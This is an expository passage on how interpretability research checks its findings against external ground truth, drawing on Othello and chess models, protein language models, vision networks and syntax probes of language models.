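The choice of description once led researchers to a wrong conclusion. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, the Othello model that most later studies use, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played. They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the figure of about 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but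 in an essentially nonlinear way.

Later researchers labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that linear probes using these labels were more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards. "Black" and "mine" can both correctly describe the same disc, and a program can check either label perfectly, but only "mine" matched the way the model stores the information.

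*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that a separate probe for each square state can recover the board, but a collection of unrelated probes doesn't capture how the model might combine the distinct concepts of square and colour.

High accuracy can also be less impressive than it looks. In Othello, a move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a disc can change colour many times. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how well someone could guess the board by remembering who placed each disc and ignoring every flip. This guess is right for 80% of squares. Garg uses it as a floor and measures how much of the remaining distance a probe covers:

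$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. For Othello it is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The linear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.74, which is worse than the 0.80 from ignoring flips, so $U = (0.74 - 0.80)/(1 - 0.80) = -0.30$. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 0.99 and covered 92% of the distance from that baseline to the ceiling, which is good evidence that the model keeps track of flips. Knowing the ceiling is an advantage of games. When Garg applied the same method to published probes of language models, the true ceiling was unknown, so Garg had to assume that it was 1.

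Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to test for a learned board without using labelled squares. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's. The representations aligned closely, in some cases even when the researchers didn't specify which activations came from the same position. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence than probes provide that the models learn the board. The alignment suggests that the models learn something in common, but models trained on the same games could share a shortcut, so the argument still needs a comparison with the real board.

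### From the board to the mechanism

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board that the probes found. They changed the model's activations until a probe reported a different colour for one disc, then checked which moves the model predicted. The rules determine which moves are legal on the altered board, so the team knew which moves the model should predict. After the edit, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the edit had no effect. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach.

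Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did much the same with a model trained on 16 million human chess games. The best probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a model with random weights. Karvonen then erased from the activations a piece that the model was about to move, while leaving the written moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. It was somewhat crude, since it also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

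These experiments show that the models use a representation of the board to choose moves, but not how the models work out the board from the list of moves or how they choose a legal move from it.

Singh and colleagues looked for the second of those steps. They trained small decision trees, flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the activation of each neuron in Othello-GPT. In the fifth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond when a particular diagonal or row makes a move legal. They then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. For squares outside the central four-by-four block, the probability of a move made legal by that pattern fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal.

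The tenfold difference is good evidence that these neurons do what their trees describe. But in more than 90% of cases the move kept over 1% of its probability, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms must be involved. They offer their trees as ground truth for testing interpretability methods. This could be a useful benchmark, but the reference circuit came from interpreting the network, not from the rules of Othello.

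Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether the model's activations also reflect the rules themselves. They distinguished moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap no opposing discs, and moves that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and separate the types of violation. The researchers then built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activations $z$ travel from one move to the next:

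$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

The detector compares these distances with those in 2,000 legal games. It flags a move if the distances become unusually short over that move and the next three, relative to the four moves before. A randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% with the best of eight SAE designs. Guessing would give 50%. The detector is fairly good at catching moves that trap nothing (76%) but poor at catching moves onto occupied squares (60%).

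Cao and colleagues can state these figures with confidence because a short program can classify every move. But they chose the types themselves, and the types overlap, since a move out of turn also traps none of the opponent's discs. They leave open whether the shorter distances affect how the model chooses moves.

They also recount a finding that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games sometimes predicts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. If someone replaces a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produces are invalid. In their view, a model can predict legal moves and pass board-state probes almost perfectly while relying largely on memorised patterns. Even with a complete record of the board, researchers would miss this unless they also tested unusual games.

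The standard is weaker still for strategy. *Othello is Solved* (2023) describes a program that never loses, which gives Othello a standard for perfect play from the opening position, but Othello-GPT learned from random moves and was not trained to win. Chess has no such program. Karvonen's chess model encodes how strong the players are, and the standard for their strength is their Elo rating, which is based on past results. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a model with random weights. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations also raised the model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. However, a rating is only an estimate of skill, and Karvonen chose two well-separated groups partly because players of similar strength are hard to tell apart.

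### Curated labels for proteins

Proteins are a harder test of premise 1 because biologists know a lot about them but far from everything. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each of the model's six layers and compared the features with 433 concepts from the Swiss-Prot database, such as binding sites and types of structure. They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

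| | Most matching units in any layer | Concepts they cover |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Individual neurons | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features, model with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

SAEs trained on the protein model with shuffled weights still produced hundreds of features for individual amino acids, which are visible in the input, but none for the Swiss-Prot concepts. The real model's matches to those concepts therefore depend on what it learned.

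However, Simon and Zou report that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of the features across the layers. The rest might represent biology that nobody has catalogued, or nothing meaningful at all, and the database can't distinguish these possibilities. The researchers asked the language model Claude to describe 1,200 features and use its descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. Researchers check a label such as "sarcasm" in a language model in essentially the same way, so for most protein features, having a database gives no special advantage.

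The matches also depend on how they are scored. One feature responds to two particular positions in a family of enzyme domains that are hundreds of amino acids long. It was right every time it was on, in 45 proteins, but it was on for only 1.1% of the amino acids that Swiss-Prot assigns to the domain, which gives an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou thought this unfair and counted a domain as found if the feature was on anywhere inside it. Their rule is sensible for a feature that is more specific than the label, but the rule alone raised the score to 1.

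Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the records. One feature that marks a short pattern called a Nudix box was strongly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no such pattern. Another database, InterPro, does list one. The team was right to check a second database, because this kept the standard independent of the model. For some bacterial enzymes, though, the team could only propose unlabeled binding sites, which it notes need further validation. If curators accepted such proposals because a model suggested them, later tests against the database would partly compare models with themselves.

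Guan, He and Zhang (2025) found a similar limit with DNA in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*. They matched features to records of sites where proteins attach to the genome, filtered by statistical thresholds. The features were fairly precise but missed a varying share of the recorded sites, and it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the model and how much from the records.

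### Geometry and machine-written descriptions

Using a protein's shape can widen the scope, because the shape exists whether or not a curator has written about it. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, described the neighbourhood of each amino acid with 44 numbers, mostly about how the chain bends, twists and touches itself. For each SAE feature in the same small version of ESM-2, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature is active.

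In the fourth layer, the predictions were better than chance for 93% of features, compared with 61% for InterPro labels of individual amino acids. However, "93% annotated" is a generous description, because most of the matches were weak. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random guessing gets about 0.01 because a typical feature is active on only 1% of a protein. About 82% of the features with significant matches scored below 0.3, which leaves roughly 17% of all features in the layer with a stronger match.

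Geometry adds detail that the database lacks. Setlur and colleagues found four features that share an InterPro label but are active in different parts of the labelled region. In the fourth layer, they could distinguish about 78% of features that shared a label by which geometry best predicted each one.

Nearly all of these shapes are predictions by AlphaFold, a program that infers a protein's structure from its sequence, rather than laboratory measurements. The researchers acknowledge that explaining one model's features with another model's predictions may be circular. They repeated the test with experimentally determined structures, but only for a small set of proteins and features. The circularity is probably a modest problem for well-studied proteins, where AlphaFold is usually very accurate. It is a bigger problem for unfamiliar proteins, where AlphaFold is less reliable and an independent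 standard would be most useful.

ESMC is a newer protein model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description of each of the 16,384 features in its SAE, according to Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*. The descriptions include 3,096 structural motifs, 2,984 binding sites and 1,189 catalytic functions. Describing every feature does not make the ground truth complete, because somebody still has to check the descriptions.

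Hu and colleagues used the features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 classes and got 78.9% right, compared with 57.3% for a method that uses only runs of three amino acids. This is good evidence that the features carry information about enzyme function. It is almost no evidence about GPT-5's descriptions, because the classifier doesn't use them, and shuffling all 16,384 would leave its accuracy unchanged. The features most useful for recognising each enzyme class have descriptions that fit its known chemistry, which is more relevant, but this covers only a handful of features.

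As with games, evidence about the mechanism comes from interventions. Simon and Zou found features that respond to glycine, an amino acid that occurs at every third position in collagen. When they increased these features at one glycine, the model assigned a higher probability to glycine at a hidden position three positions along. Increasing features that respond to any glycine affected only the position where they were increased. When Setlur and colleagues removed features from ESM-2, its predictions of which parts of the chain would touch changed correspondingly.

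These effects show that the model uses the features. Simon and Zou say that nobody has yet mapped how such features combine into circuits, and it is still unclear how much of the model's success comes from memorising common patterns. A perfect match with Swiss-Prot wouldn't show how much, because a model that memorised what a binding site looks like could match the label as well as one that learned some chemistry.

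### What people see in photographs

The vision work is older, and its best-known standard came from human annotators. *Network Dissection*, published by David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues in 2017, assembled about 63,000 images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, or had labelled the whole image with a scene or a texture. With colour labels added by computer, the collection covered about 1,200 concepts. For each unit in a vision network, they compared the labelled regions with the regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. Their score was the area in both regions divided by the area in either, the ratio Sheng and Fu used to compare lists of attention heads.

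A unit counted as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a unit highlighted a million pixels and the dataset contained a million pixels of lamps, an overlap of about 77,000 pixels would make it a "lamp detector". The annotators didn't use the network, so their labels were independent of it. But the labels covered only the listed concepts, and they were less determinate than the position on a chess board, because people can reasonably disagree about where one part of an object ends or what to call a texture.

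A match with an outline doesn't show that the network uses the unit either. In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested this by removing units from a network that recognises scenes. After they removed the 20 units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, the network could barely tell ski resorts from other scenes, which showed that it relied on those units. Several of the most important units had been labelled, from their match with outlines, as detectors of things such as snow and mountain tops.

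In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied ten curve detectors in the vision network InceptionV1, neurons that seemed to respond to curves in different orientations. Photographs rarely contain a clean curve of known size, so the team drew synthetic curves with varying radii and angles to measure exactly how each neuron's response changed as a curve rotated away from the neuron's preferred angle. They also sorted hundreds of photographs by hand to check that the neurons behaved the same way on natural images.

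The synthetic images provided nearly perfect ground truth about the input, but only for curves, which the researchers chose because they already suspected that the neurons detected them. They learned how the neurons do this by reading the network's weights. Neurons in earlier layers respond to short lines, and the weights combine lines whose angles follow the path of a curve. In a 2021 follow-up, the team wrote its own weights according to this account and replaced the original neurons with these artificial ones. The artificial neurons undid part of the damage that removing the originals had caused. This is some of the strongest evidence for a mechanism in any network, and it came from building and testing an explanation, without external ground truth about the mechanism.

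Vision researchers have since widened the range of their labels by relying less on people. CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced in 2022, names neurons using CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image. It can use any concept that someone can put into words, without anyone having to draw new outlines. But if CLIP scores an image wrongly, the label may be wrong too. Protein researchers made a similar trade-off when they used GPT-5 to describe the features of ESMC.

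*Network Dissection* used older human labels to check car detectors without an exact definition of a car, despite the objection that such a check would require one. People had outlined the cars they saw, and they agreed well enough for their outlines to be used to score a network. Annotators can label text in the same way, and linguists have already labeled the grammar of many thousands of sentences. For both "car" and "sarcasm", the quality of the standard depends on how often the annotators agree.

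## Parse trees as a standard for syntax

A dependency tree is something like the record of a chess position, but for grammar. It shows which words in a sentence depend on which others. In "Dogs near the river sleep", the verb "sleep" is the root of the tree. "Dogs" depends on "sleep" as its subject, "near" depends on "dogs", "river" on "near" and "the" on "river". Each link is an edge, and a sentence has one fewer edge than it has words.

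A treebank is a collection of sentences with their parse trees. The best known for English, the Penn Treebank, includes tens of thousands of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Around 1990, annotators marked the phrases in each sentence, and other researchers later wrote rules that convert the phrases into dependency trees. These trees are ground truth about the input, and people produced them decades before today's language models existed.

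### The structural probe

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether the activations of two early language models, ELMo and BERT, contain whole parse trees. Neither model was trained on parse trees.

At a given layer, each word $i$ has an activation vector $\mathbf{h}_i$. The probe multiplies these vectors by a matrix $B$ and measures the squared distance between the results:

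$$d_B(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j)^2 = \big(B(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j)\big)$$

The squared distance between two words should equal the number of edges between them in the tree. "Dogs" and "the", for example, are three edges apart. The numbers in $B$ are all that the probe learns, and training adjusts them to make the errors as small as possible:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s^\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| d_{T^\ell}(w_i^\ell, w_j^\ell) - d_B(\mathbf{h}_i^\ell, \mathbf{h}_j^\ell)^2 \Big|$$

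Here $d_{T^\ell}$ is the number of edges between two words in the tree for sentence $\ell$, and $|s^\ell|$ is the number of words in the sentence. Each sentence has $|s^\ell|^2$ word pairs, so the division stops long sentences from dominating.

Suppose that $B$ turns the activations for the five words into points on a plane: "dogs" at (0, 0), "near" at (1, 0), "the" at (2, 1), "river" at (1, 1) and "sleep" at (0, 1.2). (Real probes use many more dimensions.)

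| Pair of words | Edges apart in the tree | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| dogs, near | 1 | 1.00 |
| dogs, the | 3 | 5.00 |
| dogs, river | 2 | 2.00 |
| dogs, sleep | 1 | 1.44 |
| near, the | 2 | 2.00 |
| near, river | 1 | 1.00 |
| near, sleep | 2 | 2.44 |
| the, river | 1 | 1.00 |
| the, sleep | 4 | 4.04 |
| river, sleep | 3 | 1.04 |

The errors add up to 4.88. The formula counts each pair in both directions and divides by 25, so this sentence contributes 0.39 to the total that training is designed to reduce.

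The researchers turn the distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. The computer repeatedly adds the shortest link between words that are not yet connected, even indirectly. Here it adds the three links of length 1.00 and then the link between "river" and "sleep", which has length 1.04. The last link is a mistake because the subject of "sleep" is "dogs".

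The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the treebank's edges that appear in the probe's tree:

$$\text{UUAS} = \frac{\text{correct edges}}{\text{edges in the treebank's tree}} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%$$

The score doesn't account for which of two linked words depends on the other, or for the type of link, such as subject or object. Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe to predict each word's depth in the tree, which gives the direction of each link.

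A score of 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because English words often depend on their neighbours. Simply linking each word to the next one gets two of the four edges right in this sentence, and it does about as well on the Penn Treebank's test sentences:

| Source of the tree | UUAS |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 59.8 |
| Probe on ELMo | 77.0 |
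| Probe on BERT-large | 82.5 |

The untrained network has random weights, but its inputs are word vectors from the trained ELMo model. Since both networks start from the same vectors, the 17-point difference between them reflects what ELMo learned about combining words. Hewitt and Manning also found that the probes needed only 64 to 128 dimensions to reach their best scores, though the vectors in ELMo and BERT-large have 1,024.

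### Different trees for the same sentence

Some sentences have more than one correct tree. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", either child could have the telescope, and a treebank's annotators have to choose one reading. Context would usually settle which reading is meant. But linguists who understand a sentence in exactly the same way can still draw different trees for it, which is a harder problem for the idea that each sentence has one correct tree.

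*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compared two annotation schemes. Universal Dependencies (UD) generally links content words, such as nouns and verbs, directly to each other. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives a larger role to function words, such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs. In the paper's example, "the dog has chased the cat from the room", UD makes "chased" the root and links it directly to "room". SUD makes "has" the root, and links "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room".

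There are good reasons for both choices, since SUD stays closer to the visible form of the sentence and UD makes trees more similar across languages. Finnish, for example, expresses "from the room" as a single word, *huoneesta*, which depends directly on the verb, so UD's direct link between "chased" and "room" has an exact counterpart in Finnish.

The choice can change a probe's score. The tree for "Dogs near the river sleep" above and the trees that Hewitt and Manning used all treat prepositions as SUD does. UD links "dogs" directly to "river" and makes "near" depend on "river". If we scored the probe's tree against the UD tree, two of its four edges would be correct, and its UUAS would fall from 75% to 50% without any change in the model or the probe.

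Hewitt and Manning trained on distances partly because of this difficulty. Switching to UD changes six of the ten distances in the table, but none by more than one edge. A probe can therefore differ from a treebank on prepositions and still get the overall shape roughly right. UUAS gives no credit for a roughly correct shape because it counts only exact edges.

Kulmizev and colleagues trained structural probes on both kinds of tree in 13 languages. They used both the distance and the depth probe, so an edge counted as correct only if its direction was also right. On multilingual BERT, the UD probes scored 3 points higher on average than the SUD probes in the best layer for UD, and 4 points higher when the probe could combine all the layers. The difference exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but the SUD probes scored higher in several layers for Basque and Turkish. Ordinary parsers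 that the team trained on the two schemes did almost equally well (89.9% and 89.6%), so the difference between the probes isn't simply due to SUD trees being harder to predict.

The probe's average advantage on UD over SUD is only a few points, it reverses in some languages, and its size correlates with differences in the shape of the trees. UD trees are flatter, with an average height of 4.2 edges compared with 5.9 for SUD, and flatter trees may simply be easier for the probe to fit. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, labelling discs as "mine" and "theirs" almost eliminated a linear probe's errors. A gap as small as BERT's cannot show that it represents grammar in the UD style. Philosophers also dispute which grammar human speakers have.

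Agreement between annotators would not settle the choice of scheme either, because annotators follow a manual. Two people will link "chased" to "room" if they use the UD manual but not if they use the SUD manual. Agreement does show how consistently people can apply one scheme. In 2016, Yevgeni Berzak and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other on sentences from the Penn Treebank more than 90% of the time, about as often as the best parsers of that period agreed with the treebank. They also found that people who correct a parser's output tend to keep some of its mistakes.

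Many "gold" trees start as parser output, and some are never corrected by hand. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) trained its probes on trees that the Stanza parser produced for the Penn Treebank's sentences. A probe that matched these trees perfectly would also reproduce Stanza's errors. Stanza learned from human annotations and was not one of the models the paper tested, so its trees are still a fairly independent standard. But like AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes, they are probably least reliable in unusual cases.

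Even so, treebanks refute the strict version of premise 2, which says that language offers no external ground truth. People drew the trees without using the models, and the main schemes agree on most relations. The trees also cover every word in a sentence, but they describe only its grammar, so they would not help anyone decide whether a feature means "sarcasm".

### Does the probe find syntax or learn it?

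A high UUAS could mean that the model's activations contain the tree, or that the probe has learned to parse from the thousands of trees in its training data. In the second case, the probe would need only the identity and order of the words from the activations.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing about English grammar could help a probe predict these labels, so it can succeed only by memorising them. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones:

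$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that gets 95% of parts of speech right and 90% of random labels right has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Simple linear probes are generally much more selective than larger ones, which is one reason to prefer them.

A control task can expose a probe that memorises words, but a probe could also rely on their meaning instead of syntax. In "Dogs near the river sleep", it might link "dogs" to "sleep" because dogs sleep and rivers don't. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by replacing many of the words in a treebank with invented ones, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", that keep the same endings. The example might become "Plons near the drilf scrabe", which has the same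 tree.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on normal sentences and tested them on the invented ones. In one set of tests, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT). BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only the individual words and their positions. The structural probe did worse. They scored it by how well its distances ranked pairs of words, and BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words and always gives the most typical tree for the sentence's length shrank by 53%. GPT-2 scored slightly lower than a baseline that links each word to the next.

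So the probes had relied partly on meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models encode less syntax than people thought, because the probes, which had never encountered invented words in training, may be at fault. BERT's remaining lead of 20.4 points is hard to explain unless BERT encodes some information about structure that doesn't depend on familiar words.

They also point out how little the probes have to predict. There are $n^{n-2}$ ways to connect $n$ words in an undirected tree, so a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees, and some are much more common than others. If a probe also had to choose the root and one of UD's 36 labels for each edge, there would be more than a billion possibilities.

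The score also depends on how researchers train the probe. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, compared the structural probe with a simple parser that learns a matrix $B$ of exactly the same size. The parser doesn't try to match every distance. Its training compares the total length of the correct tree with that of the shortest tree:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{correct tree}} d_B(w_i, w_j) \;-\; \min_{\text{all trees}} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{tree}} d_B(w_i, w_j)$$

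In the worked example, the two trees differ only in how they attach "sleep". The correct link has an unsquared length of 1.20 and the mistaken link 1.02, so the loss is 0.18. If "dogs" and "sleep" moved close enough together to make the correct link the shorter one, the loss would be zero, even if every other distance in the table were still wrong.

The parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, including by 11.1 points in English. But when Hall Maudslay and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the distances between all pairs of words, the structural probe did better in every language. Each method did better on the measure closest to its training objective. Both used the same activations, so BERT-large's UUAS of 82.5 depends partly on the probe. We can use that score to compare models tested with the same probe, but we shouldn't read it as the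 percentage of English syntax that BERT represents.

A single average also hides large differences between kinds of edge. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored the structural probe separately on 42 grammatical relations. The probe did best on relations that involve fixed phrases and a small set of words, such as the link between "was" and "eaten", and worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "left" and "rained" in "She left because it rained".

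Three properties of the relations accounted for about 74% of these differences: how far apart the two words usually are, how much that distance varies, and how diverse the head words are (the head is the word the other depends on). The probe did worse on relations with more diverse heads. A fully abstract representation of "subject" ought to work equally well for any verb, so Vigneaux and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how abstract the models' syntax is. They found the same pattern in five models. However, all the evidence comes from the same kind of probe, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that the models use the structure it detects.

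### Changing the tree inside the model

Researchers have become more sceptical of probes. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in language models, found that the number of probing studies of BERT and similar models fell from 24 in 2022 to 9 in 2023, following an influential critique. Most of the research concerned English, and BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, so the evidence is much narrower than the number of articles suggests.

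One way to find out whether a model uses a parse tree is to change the tree encoded in its activations. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) did this in *What if This Modified That?* with ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word should be "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. The researchers adjusted BERT's activations at one layer in small steps until a probe's output matched the tree they wanted, then ran the remaining layers on the adjusted activations.

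When they used distance probes to impose the tree that groups the boy with the dog, BERT gave a higher probability to plural verbs such as "were". The effect was clearest with a three-layer probe. Probes for depth in the tree had no consistent effect, although they also predicted the trees well. None of the probes consistently changed the answers of a second BERT model, which other researchers had trained further to answer questions. This model apparently made little use of the trees, although its activations contained them too.

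Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on GPT-2 in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it often has to interpret a sentence before it is complete. For example, "Even though the band left the party" could continue with "went on", which makes "the party" the subject of a new clause, or with "I stayed", which makes it the object of "left".

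The team built three probes that predict the steps of a parser building a tree word by word. The most successful one keeps a stack, a list of the pieces of the tree built so far, and uses a small neural network to decide whether to join the top two. When they edited GPT-2's activations to fit one reading of a sentence according to this probe, the matching continuation became more likely. In the best case, its probability rose about eightfold on average. (The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, but that would be about twentyfold; eightfold is 3 bits.) Edits based on the other two probes did not have the expected effects.

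These experiments are better evidence that models use parse trees than any UUAS score, because the researchers predicted the direction of each change from the tree. The effects were modest. Eisape and colleagues call theirs small in absolute terms, and an eightfold increase from 0.1% would reach only 0.8%. An edit that does nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the tree, or the probe may have picked up a copy of the information that later layers ignore.

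### Do better trees go with better grammar?

If models rely on the trees that probes find, one might expect models with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in each pair differ slightly, and only one is acceptable, as with "The girls hurt themselves" and "The girls hurt herself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

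They found no significant overall link between accuracy on BLiMP and the scores of three kinds of probe. The structural probe's UUAS explained about 5% of the differences in accuracy between models, and a link at least that strong would appear by chance about 12% of the time.

Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only anaphor agreement, the choice between words such as "themselves" and "herself", showed a significant link, and only for two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that even this link is real. They also trained a control probe to predict similarities between word meanings, which should be unrelated to sentence structure. Its scores significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. With so many comparisons, a few such links could easily arise by chance.

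They also looked at individual sentences from four difficult sets of pairs. In each sentence they identified a critical edge, such as the link between subject and verb in a test of agreement. If the model uses this edge, it should tend to get the pair right when the probe finds the edge and wrong when the probe misses it. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models. If a probe found the edge in half the sentences and its successes were unrelated to the model's, the outcomes would match half the time, however good the model was.

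This is a serious problem for using a probe's score to predict behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the claim that models don't use trees at all. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models, and 32 models are too few to detect a weak link reliably. A model could also represent a tree correctly and then choose the wrong word for some other reason.

### Heads and neurons that handle agreement

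Recent causal studies focus on the relation between subjects and verbs. This relation is convenient to study because annotation schemes rarely disagree about a simple subject, and the correct English verb form is often obvious. For example, "the keys to the cabinet" needs "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers can then use the treebank as ground truth about the input and the correct verb as ground truth about the task. But in some languages, verbs don't change with the subject. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extends the search for the relevant attention heads to these languages, using a patching measure that doesn't need two contrasting verb forms.

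Earlier researchers found four attention heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. These heads seem to follow the parse tree, so they are natural candidates for the part of the model that identifies subjects. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested them on 48 sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is". "Amused" would be a sensible next word to describe the woman, and "dusty" to describe the window. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to "window" when the model processed the verb.

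They measured the result on a scale with two reference points:

$$\sigma = \frac{P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{window}}}{P_{\text{woman}} - P_{\text{window}}}$$

Each $P$ is the probability of "amused" when the only options are "amused" and "dusty". $P_{\text{full}}$ comes from the full sentence, $P_{\text{woman}}$ from "The woman is" and $P_{\text{window}}$ from "The window is". A score near 1 means the model treats the woman as the subject, and a score near 0 means it treats the window as the subject.

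Redirecting the heads lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still strongly favoured the real subject. It is also unclear whether these heads are special. When Timkey and Linzen redirected four randomly chosen heads instead, the effect on pairs such as "amused" and "dusty" was not significantly smaller. The four syntax heads did have a significantly larger effect on a second measure, which covers every possible next word. Other parts of GPT-2 may carry the same information, or the heads may have mattered more earlier in training.

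*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a small experiment with simple sentences that leave less room for alternatives. The sentences were designed so that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer, trained on them, had to use attention to retrieve whether the subject was singular or plural. Probes could read hierarchical information from the model's activations, but the model did not need that information to choose the right verb. In three of four training runs, blocking the attention link from the subject to the verb in the second layer made its accuracy collapse. In the fourth run, part of the information about the subject's number went through the first layer instead.

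In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) started from the model's behaviour instead of looking for attention that follows the parse tree. They searched Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, for components that affect the choice between singular and plural verbs. Their final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the subject, the head carries information about the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons influence which verb form it predicts.

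The researchers define the agreement gap $G$ as the average logarithm of how many times more probable the right verb is than the wrong one. In the intact model $G$ is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 30 times as probable. They then tested whether the circuit is necessary, by replacing its activations with their averages, and whether it is sufficient, by inserting activations from a sentence whose subject has the other number:

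$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\% \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = 83\%$$

With averaged activations, the gap fell to 0.76, and the right verb was only about twice as probable as the wrong one. With activations from the other sentence, the gap fell to −2.29, so the model usually preferred the verb that matched the other sentence's subject. A perfect swap would have produced a gap of −3.48. The circuit did almost as well on sentences from Wikipedia, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency, although the team had found it using artificial sentences from a single template.

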